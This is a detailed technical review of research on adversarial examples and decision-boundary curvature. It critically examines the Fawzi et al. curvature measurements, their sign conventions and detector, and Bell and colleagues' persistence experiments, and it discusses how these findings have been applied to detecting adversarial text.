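# Adversarial examples and curved decision boundaries: the Fawzi et al. (2018) analysis and what it means for text models

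## Decision boundaries, curvature and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, without altering its meaning, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The classifier may sort photographs, filter spam, or separate favourable film reviews from hostile ones. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) illustrates this with a network that labels a photograph "whale" and then, after a change too faint to notice, "turtle".

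Some explanations for this weakness are geometric. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how the surfaces that separate one label from another bend near ordinary images, and linked the bending to the networks' vulnerability. Later authors, including some who work on text, cite the paper for a stronger claim, that adversarial examples are unstable because they lie in sharply curved regions. Whether that claim is right depends a good deal on what "curved" means and on which side of the surface the curvature is measured from.

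### Scores, boundaries and the smallest perturbation

A classifier takes a list of d numbers as input. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each input x is a point in a d-dimensional space, where distances and angles behave as they do in two dimensions. The classifier computes a score f_k(x) for every class k, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many networks turn the scores into probabilities at the last step, which preserves their order and so doesn't change the label.

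Pick two classes, i and j, and subtract one score from the other:

F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x)

F is positive where class i outscores class j, negative where j outscores i, and zero where they tie. The points where F = 0 and no third class scores higher make up the decision boundary between the two classes. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space it divides, so it is a curve in two dimensions and a surface in three.

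The smallest perturbation, r(x), is the shortest change that moves the input x across the decision boundary. Length here is Euclidean (the square root of the summed squares), so |r(x)| is the distance from x to the boundary. The vector r(x) meets the boundary at a right angle. We can see this by picturing a spherical balloon centred on x that grows until it first touches the boundary, at the point z = x + r(x). The balloon and the boundary must share a tangent plane at z, since otherwise the balloon would already have crossed the boundary, and the balloon's radius is perpendicular to that plane. Minimising |r|² subject to F(x + r) = 0 gives the same result, because it forces r to line up with the gradient of F at z. Fawzi and colleagues note in their 2017 overview that this holds only for Euclidean length. If an attacker instead limits the largest change to any single pixel, the balloon is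 replaced by a box, which can touch the boundary at a corner, so the smallest perturbation need not be perpendicular to the boundary.

Attacks approximate r(x) because an exhaustive search of 3,072 dimensions is infeasible. The 2018 measurements used DeepFool, which treats the classifier's scores as linear near x, steps to where the boundary would be if they were, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

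For CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two networks that classify ImageNet photographs, the average adversarial perturbation is a hundredth of the length of a typical image, according to the overview. Random noise must be larger by a factor of about √d to change the label, because a random direction in d-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to r(x), and only about 1/√d of its length points toward the boundary. For the small colour picture, √d is about 55. An image can therefore be very close to a boundary and still keep its label under a fair amount of random noise, which matters for any test that perturbs inputs at random and observes the effect.

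### Measuring the bend

The gradient and Hessian of F are enough to describe how a boundary bends. The gradient, ∇F, is the list of F's slopes, one for each input number. It points in the direction in which F rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. At a boundary point, it is perpendicular to the boundary. The Hessian, H, is a d-by-d table showing how each slope changes as one moves along each coordinate.

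Now take a point z on the boundary and a direction v that runs along the boundary there. Slice the space with the flat plane that contains both v and ∇F. The boundary appears in the slice as a curve, and the curvature of that curve at z is the normal curvature in direction v. Fawzi and colleagues compute it as

κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (|v|² |∇F(z)|)

The numerator measures how F's slope along v changes as one moves along v. Dividing by |v|² removes the effect of v's length, and dividing by |∇F| removes the effect of the scores' scale. For example, multiplying every score by ten leaves the boundary where it was and multiplies both H and ∇F by ten, so κ stays the same.

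For example, let F = x² + y² − R² on a plane, so that the boundary is a circle of radius R, with class i outside it and class j inside. The gradient is (2x, 2y), which has length 2R everywhere on the circle. The Hessian is 2I, where I is the identity matrix, so vᵀHv = 2|v|² for every direction v. The formula therefore gives a curvature of 2/(2R) = 1/R, which decreases as the circle gets larger, as expected.

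In two dimensions, there is only one direction along the boundary. In d dimensions there are d − 1 perpendicular ones, and the boundary may bend differently along each. The first principal direction is the one with the greatest curvature, and each later one has the greatest curvature among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The curvatures along them are the principal curvatures. They are the eigenvalues of PHP/|∇F|, where P removes the component of a vector perpendicular to the boundary. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, describe each principal curvature more simply as how much the surface curves as you move from a given point in the corresponding direction.

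The mean curvature is the average of all d − 1 principal curvatures, and it can be zero even where the boundary is curved. A saddle that bends up with curvature 1 along one axis and down with curvature 1 along the other has a mean curvature of zero at its centre, but it is not flat anywhere near there. A boundary with thousands of flat directions and a few sharply curved ones can also have a mean close to zero. "Highly curved" might therefore refer to the mean or to the few largest curvatures, which can be high even when the mean is low.

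A flat boundary does not imply a simple function either. For example, F = x(1 + y²) is far from linear, but its boundary is the straight line x = 0. The 2017 overview includes pictures of strongly nonlinear functions with straight boundaries. The curvature of the boundary is therefore different from the curvature of a network's scores or of its loss (the training error for a given input), although papers on robustness switch between the two rather freely.

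The Hessian is also hard to interpret for the many networks that use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so the Hessian is strictly zero on each piece and undefined where the pieces meet. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that a smooth function approximates the network well at a scale somewhat coarser than the pieces. That is reasonable, but it means that the measured curvature depends on the scale chosen.

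### Two sides of the same boundary

The same stretch of a circle bends towards a point just inside it and away from a point just outside it, so the sign of its curvature depends on which side the point is on. In the formula, changing sides swaps i and j, which turns F into −F. The Hessian then changes sign but the length of the gradient does not, so 1/R becomes −1/R.

The sign of the curvature therefore depends on which side of the boundary the point is on. From here on, curvature is positive where the boundary curves around the point under discussion and negative where it bulges towards that point. In the formula, i is the class on the far side of the boundary and j is the point's own class. The curvature is +1/R for the inner dot and −1/R for the outer dot.

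This is the usage in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper about single changes that alter the label of most images. The 2018 paper's usage is less clear. It reports that curvature near ordinary images tends to be negative, and according to a footnote, the sign depends on the normal vector and the position of x. But the most natural reading of its definition of F takes i to be the image's own class, which would reverse every sign. In an earlier version, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), the text gives ordinary images a negative mean curvature, but a table labels it positive.

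The detection algorithm in that earlier version is the best guide, because an algorithm has to specify a sign convention. It subtracts the score of the input's current class from the score of each rival, as we do here, and classifies an input as clean when the mean curvature is low. This agrees with the text, so the table's labels are probably swapped. On this reading, the boundary bulges slightly towards an ordinary image and curls slightly around an adversarial one. The reading is tentative because it is inferred from the order of a subtraction.

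Jetley and colleagues, summarising the 2018 findings, say that the mean curvature of the decision boundary near an adversarial image typically has the opposite sign to that near the original. An attack that takes the shortest route lands just beyond the boundary, so the nearest stretch of boundary is the same as before but is now measured from the other side. Its curvature therefore has to change sign, whichever sign it had near the original. The flip can still help detect adversarial images if ordinary images reliably have one sign, but it does not show that the boundary bends more sharply near adversarial examples than near the original images.

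### Inputs made of words

A language model must turn text into numbers before this geometry can apply. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The model then computes further embeddings, including one for the whole text, and a classifier can draw a boundary through the space they occupy. But an attacker can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. In a word-substitution attack, the attacker finds the words that most affect the classifier's score and swaps them for near-synonyms until the label changes. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" favourable, but labels it unfavourable when "splendid" replaces "superb". The second version is an adversarial example, since no reader would think the reviewer's opinion had changed. Such a swap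 jumps from one point to another with no permitted inputs in between, so it is less clear what the "smallest perturbation" means. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect most of the geometric findings to carry over from images to language in principle, but only if distance in something like an embedding space is a sensible measure of how much a text has changed.

### The claim and its two explanations

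Detectors for adversarial text use the claim that adversarial examples lie in regions where the decision boundary is highly curved and are therefore unstable, meaning that the model's label, score or internal representation tends to change when the input is slightly disturbed. A method that measures one of these may not work with another. The claim also differs from its source, since Fawzi et al. (2018) found that networks are vulnerable along certain curved *directions*. The claim that adversarial examples occupy curved *regions* needs separate evidence.

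The curvature explanation for the instability is that the boundary bends around adversarial examples, so small steps in many directions lead back across it. The competing closeness explanation is that attacks generally stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the adversarial example just across a boundary, where a small disturbance can move it back whether or not the boundary is curved. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues partly accept both. They write in their main text that highly curved directions explain why so many attacks succeed. In a footnote to that sentence, they acknowledge that, for classifiers in general, how easily one can be fooled depends on the distance to the boundary and not on its shape, and that for neural networks the link with curvature seems to be a correlation.

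A circular boundary shows why curvature and distance to the boundary are so hard to separate. If a point inside a circle of radius R is a distance a from the boundary and moves sideways, at right angles to the shortest way out, then by Pythagoras it crosses after a distance of √(2Ra − a²). With R = 10 and a = 0.1, that distance is 1.41. Reducing R to 1 shortens it to 0.44, and reducing a to 0.01 instead shortens it to 0.45, so someone who saw only the sideways steps could not tell which had changed. If the boundary were straight, or if the point lay outside the circle, a sideways step would never cross.

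When the number of dimensions d is large, random noise of length s moves a point by roughly s/√d directly toward or away from the nearest part of the boundary, and by nearly s sideways. The sideways movement narrows the gap by about κ̄s²/2, where κ̄ is the mean curvature, because the mean curvature is the average of the normal curvature over random directions along the boundary. The label changes when the movement toward the boundary and this narrowing add up to more than a, the original distance to the boundary. Curvature can therefore make a point more fragile, but a wider original gap requires more curvature.

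The strongest theoretical result in favour of curvature comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They prove that if a boundary has curvature of at least κ along most directions in a shared m-dimensional subspace, then a single perturbation of length about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ changes the label of most images. More curvature means a smaller perturbation. But to keep the proof simple, they assume that every image lies at distance 1 from the boundary, so the formula doesn't show how the length of the perturbation depends on that distance.

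Pushing an adversarial example past the boundary, further into the wrong class, can distinguish between the explanations for its instability. If closeness to the boundary is the cause, the example should become as stable as an ordinary input. If curvature is the cause, it should stay unstable, provided that the boundary curves enough to enclose the point, because no point in a pocket of radius R can be further than R from the boundary.

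## What Fawzi and colleagues measured in 2018

Fawzi and colleagues began their 2018 paper with an experiment whose result counts against the idea that adversarial examples sit in small bubbles of the wrong class, cut off from the real members of that class. Such bubbles would have explained why a slight disturbance moves adversarial examples out of that class. The researchers then measured how the decision boundary bends near ordinary images, and finally used its curvature to build a detector of adversarial images.

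### Connected regions

Fawzi and colleagues tested whether two images that a network labels "puma" can be joined by a path along which the label never changes. They could not check every path in a space of more than 150,000 dimensions, so they wrote a search procedure. It first classifies the midpoint of the straight line between the two images. If the midpoint gets a different label, the procedure adds the smallest perturbation that makes the network label it "puma". It then samples points along the two segments that join this point to the images, at a spacing 10,000 times smaller than the distance between the original images. If any of these points has the wrong label, the procedure repeats these steps on each segment.

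Fawzi and colleagues ran their path-finding procedure on CaffeNet with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three scenarios. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs from the validation set (images held back from training) that the network gave the same label. In the second, one was an ordinary photograph and the other was an adversarial example, a picture of something else perturbed until the network gave it the same label as the first. In the third, the second image was random noise perturbed in the same way. The procedure found paths in all three scenarios, with ten intermediate points on average, and results were similar for GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 (three deeper ImageNet classifiers). In the 2017 preprint, Fawzi and colleagues concluded that a continuous path always exists. They were more cautious in the published version, where they acknowledged in a footnote that the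 decision boundary could cross the path between neighbouring sample points.

The second scenario is the important one for the curvature explanation. A false puma turns out to be in the same connected region as the real pumas, so it can't be in an isolated pocket, but it could still be in a dent or a narrow inlet.

The paths were also almost straight. Their average length was 1.0001 times the distance between their ends, and by Pythagoras, a path of that length can stray from the straight line by at most 0.7% of that distance. Such a small detour isn't surprising, because the procedure repairs each midpoint with what is in effect an adversarial perturbation. If a tiny change can give almost any image almost any label, nearly straight paths between images with the same label are largely to be expected, although the stretches between the repaired points must keep the label too. The experiment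 therefore partly measures the networks' vulnerability to small perturbations, and reveals less about the natural shape of the classes than the phrase "connected regions" suggests.

A region can be connected without being convex. In a convex region, any blend of two or more members is also a member. For networks trained on ImageNet, random blends of two images from the same region stayed in it about 80% of the time. The percentage fell with more images, and according to the preprint, blends of five or more usually left the region. The boundary must therefore bulge inward somewhere.

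### The curvature profile

Moosavi Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019), describes a puzzle from the group's earlier work that lay behind the curvature measurements. When the researchers looked for the worst perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace, the networks behaved as though their boundaries were nearly flat. But universal perturbations, single changes that alter the labels of most images, seemed to require strongly curved boundaries.

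Fawzi and colleagues trained two small networks, LeNet and NiN ("Network in Network"), on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes. They picked 1,000 validation images at random and used DeepFool to find the nearest boundary point, z = x + r(x), to each image x. They then computed the 3,071 principal curvatures at each point and averaged the curvature profiles over the images.

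The large majority of the curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and more of these were negative than positive. This resolves the puzzle, because a randomly chosen subspace mostly misses the few curved directions, while a universal perturbation can lie along them.

The scale of the curvature plot in the thesis is marked from −0.04 to 0.02. A curvature of magnitude 0.04 corresponds to a circle of radius 25, in whatever units the pixel values use. That is a tight bend for an image 20 units from the boundary, but a very gentle one for an image 0.1 units away. The preprint gives no distances alongside the curvatures, so "significantly curved" can only mean curved compared with the other directions.

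The profile also matters for tests that add random noise to an input, because the effect of the noise depends on the mean curvature and hardly at all on a few extreme values. Suppose fifty of the 3,071 directions had a curvature of −0.03 and the rest were flat. The mean would be about −0.0005, a sixtieth of the curvature in the bent directions, so random noise would have almost the same effect as it would if the boundary were flat.

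The negative bias means that the boundary tends to bulge towards ordinary images. Fawzi and colleagues found it for different images, for both networks, and for ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. The boundary can bulge towards images on both sides, even though any stretch that bulges towards one side must curve away from the other. Moosavi Dezfooli explains how in a footnote to the thesis. Natural images are so sparse in a space of thousands of dimensions that no two face each other across the same stretch of boundary, so a boundary that waves back and forth can bulge towards all of them. This argument shows that the bias is possible, but it doesn't explain why training should produce it.

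### Shared directions and where attacks point

Fawzi and colleagues then tested whether the boundary bends in the same directions near different images. They took 100 training images, computed the most curved principal directions at the boundary point of each, and pooled these directions in one matrix. The leading singular vectors of that matrix are the directions that recur most strongly across the images. The first few look like small patches of stripes, similar to the Gabor filters used to detect edges.

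They then took 1,000 boundary points near images they had not used in this calculation. At each point they divided the curvature along a shared direction by the average curvature along random directions, ignoring signs. For the leading shared directions in LeNet, the ratio was well above one, on a plot whose scale runs to 12, so the directions do carry over to new images. However, the comparison favors a high ratio because the curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all the principal curvatures. Most of these are near zero and the others partly cancel, which makes the denominator very small.

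The first 200 shared directions span a subspace that the authors call S. They used it in two tests. In one, they added noise to validation images, with lengths on a scale from 5% to 35% of a typical image's length, and confined the noise either to S or to the directions perpendicular to S. LeNet mislabelled far more images when the noise lay in S. In the other test, they measured how much of various perturbations lies in S:

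| Type of vector | Share of length in S, LeNet | Share of length in S, NiN | Share of squared length, LeNet | Share of squared length, NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Adversarial perturbation (DeepFool) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 41% | 36% |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1% | 1% |
| Image gradient | 0.22 | 0.24 | 5% | 6% |

The figure for random noise is what chance would give. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, so 200 of them hold 200/3,072 of it, or 6.5%, and the square root of that is 0.255. Adversarial perturbations tend strongly toward S, with about six times as much of their squared length there as chance would give. But because squared lengths add across perpendicular directions, a share of 0.64 for LeNet leaves 59% of the perturbations' squared length outside S, where the boundary is comparatively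 flat. For NiN the figure is 64%. In their abstract, Fawzi and colleagues write that the curved directions "characterize the directions to which the classifier is the most vulnerable". That is somewhat strong as a description of a typical attack, since most of its squared length lies outside those directions.

The last two rows of the table serve roughly as controls. The share for differences between images is well below chance, which Fawzi and colleagues connect with the finding that straight paths between images tend to stay in one class. Adding a little of the image gradient, the pattern of brightness changes across a picture, has roughly the same effect as shifting the picture sideways. Fawzi and colleagues take the gradient's low share as a sign that the networks have learned to ignore small shifts. But 0.22 and 0.24 are barely below the chance level of 0.25, so they show little more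 than that S does not contain an unusually large share of such shifts.

The overlap of 0.64 for adversarial perturbations can only come from pooling directions across images. An image's adversarial perturbation is the smallest one that reaches the boundary, so it meets the boundary at a right angle. The principal directions at that point, in which the boundary bends, run along the boundary, so the perturbation has no component in any of them.

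Some overlap between curved directions and attack directions follows from the geometry of any boundary that bends in only a few directions. Curvature is the rate at which the perpendicular to the boundary turns. If the boundary bends along some direction u near one image, its perpendicular tilts towards u or away from it a little further along. Near other images, the perpendicular may then have a large component along u, and those perpendiculars are the directions of the other images' adversarial perturbations. On a perfectly flat boundary, all the perpendiculars would be parallel and there would be no curved directions. Networks are therefore vulnerable along curved directions when the images are taken together, but this does not imply that the boundary bends sharply around any particular adversarial example.

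The noise test has a similar weakness, because a flat boundary could produce much of the same effect. Random noise of length s within S has a typical component of 0.64s/√200, or 0.045s, along an image's adversarial direction. For noise of the same length perpendicular to S, the component is 0.77s/√2,872, or 0.014s, where 0.77 is the share of the adversarial perturbation's length outside S. Noise in S would therefore reach a flat boundary at about a third of the length. To isolate curvature, Fawzi and colleagues would have needed a second subspace that holds as much of the adversarial perturbations as S does but in which the boundary is flat, and they didn't test one.

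An experiment in the thesis comes closer to this. Moosavi Dezfooli drew random perturbations from two subspaces, one built from directions in which the boundary curves around the images and the other from the adversarial perturbations themselves. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, perturbations from the first changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, and the best from the second changed 65%. For CaffeNet on ImageNet, the figures were 67% and 38%, while an algorithm designed to find universal perturbations reached 85%. Curvature evidently helps when one perturbation has to work on many images. But such perturbations are usually much longer than the smallest one that changes each image's label, and the effect of curvature grows with the square of the length, so the advantage may not hold for an ordinary attack, which takes a short step tailored to one image.

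This experiment used only positive curvature, which matters because a sideways step brings an image closer to the boundary only where the boundary curves around it. The 2018 paper is vague on this point. Its "largest" principal directions could mean those with the most positive curvature or those with curvature largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative, and the ratio used to check them ignores signs.

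Jetley and colleagues extended the analysis to other networks and datasets and arrived at a different account of the curved directions. They projected images onto the most curved directions for each class and discarded the rest. In many cases a fairly small number of directions was enough for the network to classify the images almost as well as before, and it made little difference whether the curvature was positive or negative. They concluded that these are simply the directions a network uses to tell classes apart. They could also find an equally useful set of directions without computing curvature, by stacking up DeepFool perturbations and extracting the main directions from the stack. If so, the directions of high curvature are largely the directions in which the scores change fastest, and it is hard to credit the vulnerability to the curvature alone. (Their method leaves out the projection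 onto the boundary, so strictly speaking it measures how the scores curve and only approximately how the boundary does.)

### A detector based on the sign of the curvature

The last part of the work uses the negative bias to detect attacks. If the boundary bulges towards ordinary images, it will curve around an image that has just crossed it, so the sign of the mean curvature should reveal the attack.

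On the CIFAR-10 test set, the sign was as expected for 97% of original images and 96% of perturbed ones with LeNet, and for 94% and 93% with NiN. The two figures for each network are close because the sign has to flip when an attack takes the shortest route across the boundary. The figures for original images matter more because they show how consistent the bias is near ordinary images.

Computing every principal curvature is infeasible for ImageNet, because GoogLeNet takes about 150,000 numbers as input and its Hessian has more than 20 billion entries. Fawzi and colleagues instead estimate the mean curvature by drawing random unit vectors v and averaging vᵀGv, where G is the Hessian restricted to the boundary and divided by the length of the gradient. This average converges to the mean curvature as the number of draws grows. The calculation needs only the product of G with each v, so they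 don't have to compute G itself.

They also take two shortcuts. First, they evaluate G at the input x, which avoids searching for the nearest boundary point z. This gives the curvature of the surface through x on which the difference between the two scores is constant. That surface practically coincides with the boundary for an image that DeepFool has just pushed over it, but for a clean image it lies some way off and may have a different curvature. Second, they average over the boundaries with all the other classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and few of those boundaries are likely to be near a given image. The number that the detector compares with its threshold is therefore only a rough measure of the curvature of the nearest decision boundary.

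On GoogLeNet, the detector separated clean images from DeepFool images with more than 95% accuracy at the best threshold. Fawzi and colleagues report that it beat SafetyNet, a detector published the same year by Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, and it needs no training on adversarial examples. It also predicts a flagged image's original label by choosing the class whose boundary has the greatest positive curvature. With the threshold at zero, the prediction was right for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

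The preprint doesn't compare these numbers with a simple baseline. When DeepFool stops, the top two scores are nearly tied, and the runner-up is normally the original class. One could flag any image with a near-tie and return the runner-up as its label, without measuring curvature. This would probably recover more labels than the curvature method did. Without that comparison, the curvature detector's success doesn't show that curvature provides information beyond closeness to the boundary.

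Fawzi and colleagues also multiplied the perturbations by 2 and by 5 and ran the detector on GoogLeNet again. Accuracy fell as the factor rose. If the boundary is roughly flat along the way, doubling the perturbation puts the image about as far beyond the boundary as the original was in front of it, and a factor of 5 puts it about four times as far. They attribute the decline to the detector's reliance on local geometry and recommend using it alongside other detectors, which work least well on very small perturbations. The closeness explanation also predicts a decline with distance. All the attacks in these tests came from DeepFool, which is not designed to evade a detector.

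### Errors and gaps in the method

The signs in the preprint's table of CIFAR-10 percentages contradict the text, so anyone reproducing the detector has to correct the published description first. The table lists 97% and 94% of original samples under "positive", and 96% and 93% of perturbed samples under "negative". Swapping the labels would not weaken the evidence for a consistent sign, but a reader who followed the table as printed would set the detector's threshold backwards.

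The pseudocode has a more obvious mistake. It sets the variable "perturbed" to false both when the estimated curvature is below the threshold and when it is above, where it then returns a corrected label. The second "false" must be a slip for "true", since a program following the printed version would never flag anything. Both errors remain in Moosavi Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, which has a chapter based on the paper. The formula for restricting the Hessian to the boundary is also incomplete, because subtracting the product of the gradient with itself removes the perpendicular component correctly only if the gradient has length one.

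A more serious gap concerns ReLU networks, which include NiN and the ImageNet networks. Taken literally, the curvature formula gives zero for them everywhere except where their linear pieces meet, so Fawzi and colleagues must have used some approximation. The preprint doesn't describe one, and *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks (Supplementary material)* contains only illustrations of paths from the first experiment.

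Jetley and colleagues fill the gap in an appendix. They explain that they and the papers they build on computed curvature by finite differences, and they are in a good position to know, since Moosavi-Dezfooli gave them his code for the curvature analysis. In this method, one computes the gradient of F at a point z and again after a small step of length h in direction v, and divides the change by h:

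Hv ≈ (∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z)) / h

For a smooth function, the estimated curvature stops changing once the step h is small enough, but for a ReLU network it never settles. Suppose the slope of F along v jumps by 0.1 at a kink half a unit away, and the gradient has length one. A step of 1 crosses the kink and gives a curvature of 0.1. A step of 0.6 also crosses it and gives 0.17, while a step of 0.4 falls short and gives zero. A real network has many kinks, and a step that crosses many of them averages over their jumps, so it measures a smoothed version of the boundary. The degree of smoothing depends on h, and the preprint does not report the value of h.

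The step size matters less for the paper's comparisons than for its absolute numbers. If Fawzi and colleagues used the same step throughout, it is still meaningful that some directions are far more curved than others, that these directions recur across images, and that one sign of curvature predominates. Checking a claim that the curvature at some point is "high" would require knowing the step size.

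### How later papers describe the findings

Tuck and Verma (2025) present a detector for adversarial text in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*. They base it on what they call "a crucial theoretical foundation", the claim that adversarial examples lie close to a decision boundary and "in regions of high curvature", so a slight change to one can flip its label. They cite two papers for this claim, the first being Fawzi et al. (2018).

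The adversarial images in the 2018 paper do lie near the decision boundary, if only because DeepFool looks for the shortest way across it. The claim that they lie in regions of high curvature goes beyond the measurements. Fawzi and colleagues computed their curvature profile at boundary points that are practically the same as DeepFool's adversarial examples, so the profile does describe the boundary around those examples. It shows a boundary that is flat in the large majority of directions and curved in a few. Calling this a region of high curvature would require comparing it with other parts of the boundary, for example halfway between two ordinary images of different classes. Fawzi and colleagues did not make that comparison. The whole boundary might have the same shape, in which case curvature could not distinguish adversarial examples from other points near the boundary.

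Fawzi and colleagues also did not test whether adversarial examples are unstable. They added noise to ordinary validation images and counted how many changed label, but never did the same with adversarial ones. The sign of the mean curvature comes closest to supporting the later claim, since a boundary that curls around a point makes that point more fragile. But they published only how often the sign was positive or negative. Without the size of the mean curvature and the distance to the boundary, nobody can work out whether the curling makes a noticeable difference.

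The second paper that Tuck and Verma cite, *Persistent Classification* by Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), describes the 2018 findings more carefully. It states that decision boundaries tend to have highly curved regions, that these tend towards negative curvature, and that classes are therefore highly non-convex. This description keeps the sign of the curvature and makes no claim about where adversarial examples are. However, it refers to curved regions, whereas the 2018 finding was about a few curved directions. "Highly non-convex" is also a little hard to reconcile with nearly straight paths between images of the same class and with blends of two images that keep their label four times out of five.

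The 2018 paper also studies only images, and its perturbations are continuous changes to pixel values. Tuck and Verma acknowledge that they go further by presenting as a hypothesis their claim that the instability extends from the decision boundary to a language model's internal representations. Even for images, their citation to Bell and colleagues is more relevant to the instability of adversarial examples themselves than their citation to the 2018 paper. Bell and colleagues added random noise to adversarial and natural images and measured the persistence of each, which is the largest level of noise at which an image keeps its label in a set share of samples.

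## The case that adversarial examples sit in curved, unstable regions

Bell and colleagues chose persistence because they wanted a measure of stability that also reflects the shape of the nearby boundary. Distance to the boundary does not capture that shape, because it depends only on the nearest point.

### Persistence and its units

Write C(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an image x, and x′ for a copy of x with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The image is (γ, σ)-stable if

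P[C(x′) = C(x)] ≥ γ

An image x is (γ, σ)-stable if at least a share γ of its copies with noise level σ keep its label. The γ-persistence of x is the largest noise level σ* such that x is (γ, σ)-stable for every σ below σ*. Bell and colleagues nearly always use γ = 0.7. They call the choice arbitrary, but a value close to 1 would require many more samples, because copies that change label would be rare. With γ = 0.7, a thin spike of another class also hardly affects the result, even if it comes very close to the image.

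They estimate persistence by bisection. The search starts with noise levels of 0.5 and 1.5. It halves the lower one until at least 70% of the noisy copies keep their label, and doubles the upper one until fewer than 70% do. It then tests the midpoint, which replaces the lower level if more than 70% of the copies keep their label and the upper level otherwise, and repeats this step until the share is close enough to 70%. This works if the share falls steadily as the noise grows. If the share dips below 70% at a low noise level and then recovers, the search can miss the dip and return a higher persistence than the definition allows.

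To compare persistence with the size of an attack, we need both in the same units. In n dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ has a length close to σ√n. Bell and colleagues measure the size of an attack by its "distortion", the length of the perturbation divided by √n. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell's 2024 dissertation, gives the formula in full. Distortion and σ therefore both describe a typical change per pixel value, and an attack with a distortion of 0.1 is about as long as noise with σ = 0.1.

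### Results for digits and photographs

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Bell and colleagues made nine adversarial versions of a picture of a "1", one for each other digit. They then added noise at 100 levels, with 1,000 samples at each. The original's label was very stable, while all nine adversarial labels disappeared quickly as the noise increased. In a larger comparison, 1,800 adversarial pictures tended to have much lower persistence than 1,800 ordinary ones.

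They then attacked fourteen networks of different sizes with L-BFGS, which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation that changes the label. The table gives some of the results, averaged over 300 ordinary and 300 adversarial pictures per network. FC networks are fully connected, and C networks are convolutional, with the number after the hyphen giving the number of channels.

| Network | Persistence, adversarial | Persistence, ordinary | Distortion | Test accuracy |
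|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC10-4 | 1.68 | 0.93 | 0.123 | 92.1% |
| FC10-2 | 4.25 | 1.37 | 0.178 | 90.8% |
| FC10-0 | 12.22 | 1.92 | 0.278 | 86.9% |
| FC100-100-10 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.086 | 97.3% |
| C-2 | 0.027 | 3.33 | 0.09 | 95.9% |
| C-32 | 0.084 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 99.0% |
| C-512 | 0.093 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 99.2% |

For C-512, random noise has to be about eight times as long as the attack to change the label of 30% of the noisy copies of an ordinary picture. For an adversarial picture, noise about as long as the attack is enough. So adversarial pictures are much less stable than ordinary ones, although about 70% of their noisy copies still keep their label at that noise level.

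For ImageNet, Bell and colleagues used photographs of goldfinches to attack two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, aiming for 28 randomly chosen wrong classes. On VGG-16, the average persistence was 0.0146 for the ordinary photographs and 0.0011 for the adversarial ones, a ratio of 13. On AlexNet, it was 0.0155 and 0.0049, a ratio of about 3. The results for separate attack methods were similar. All the ordinary photographs came from one class, so the averages may not be typical of ImageNet.

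The ImageNet persistence figures are hard to compare with the attack sizes. The average distortion on VGG-16 was 0.0154. At face value, random noise slightly smaller than the attack would make an ordinary photograph's label unstable, although random noise normally has to be many times larger than an attack to do that. In another experiment on the same network, Bell and colleagues tracked the labels of a noisy goldfinch image up to σ = 2, more than a hundred times the average persistence. They do not state the pixel scale for either experiment, so the numbers may be in different units. Their argument relies on the ratio between ordinary and adversarial persistence, which doesn't depend on the scale.

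When Bell and colleagues added noise to adversarial images, the noise often moved an image into a third class rather than back to its original one. For a goldfinch that VGG-16 had been fooled into labelling "indigo bunting", the label "goldfinch" came back only briefly before other labels took over. In some other cases, the original label was never the most common one. Such images seem to lie close to several classes. Several flat boundaries that meet at a corner could enclose an image as effectively as one curved boundary, and Bell and colleagues allow for this when they write that adversarial examples arise inside "cones or high curvature regions". But a corner between three classes differs from the curvature that Fawzi and colleagues measured in 2018, which is how the boundary between two classes bends.

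### Networks whose adversarial examples are more stable

In the first three rows of the table, by contrast, adversarial pictures were more persistent than ordinary ones. In FC10-0, the most strongly regularised of these networks (training penalised large weights), adversarial pictures had a persistence of 12.22, against 1.92 for ordinary ones. Bell and colleagues explain that attacks on such simple networks need so much distortion that the result is often more stable than an ordinary picture. They take this as a sign that these networks lack the sharp, cone-shaped regions that seem to surround adversarial examples in more complicated networks.

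The simple networks have a single layer, so each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values with negative results replaced by zero, and the boundary between two classes is flat wherever both scores are positive. Their adversarial examples are stable, which fits the curvature explanation, since a flat boundary has no pockets. But a point that has only just crossed a flat boundary would still be unstable, so the attacks must have pushed these pictures well past it. The result therefore also fits the closeness explanation.

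An average of 12.22 is also strange as a measure of local geometry. MNIST pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 12 completely hides the picture. At that level, the measurement mostly shows which label the network gives to pure noise. If the network assigns most noise to one class, every picture in that class will have an enormous persistence, and a few such values can dominate the average.

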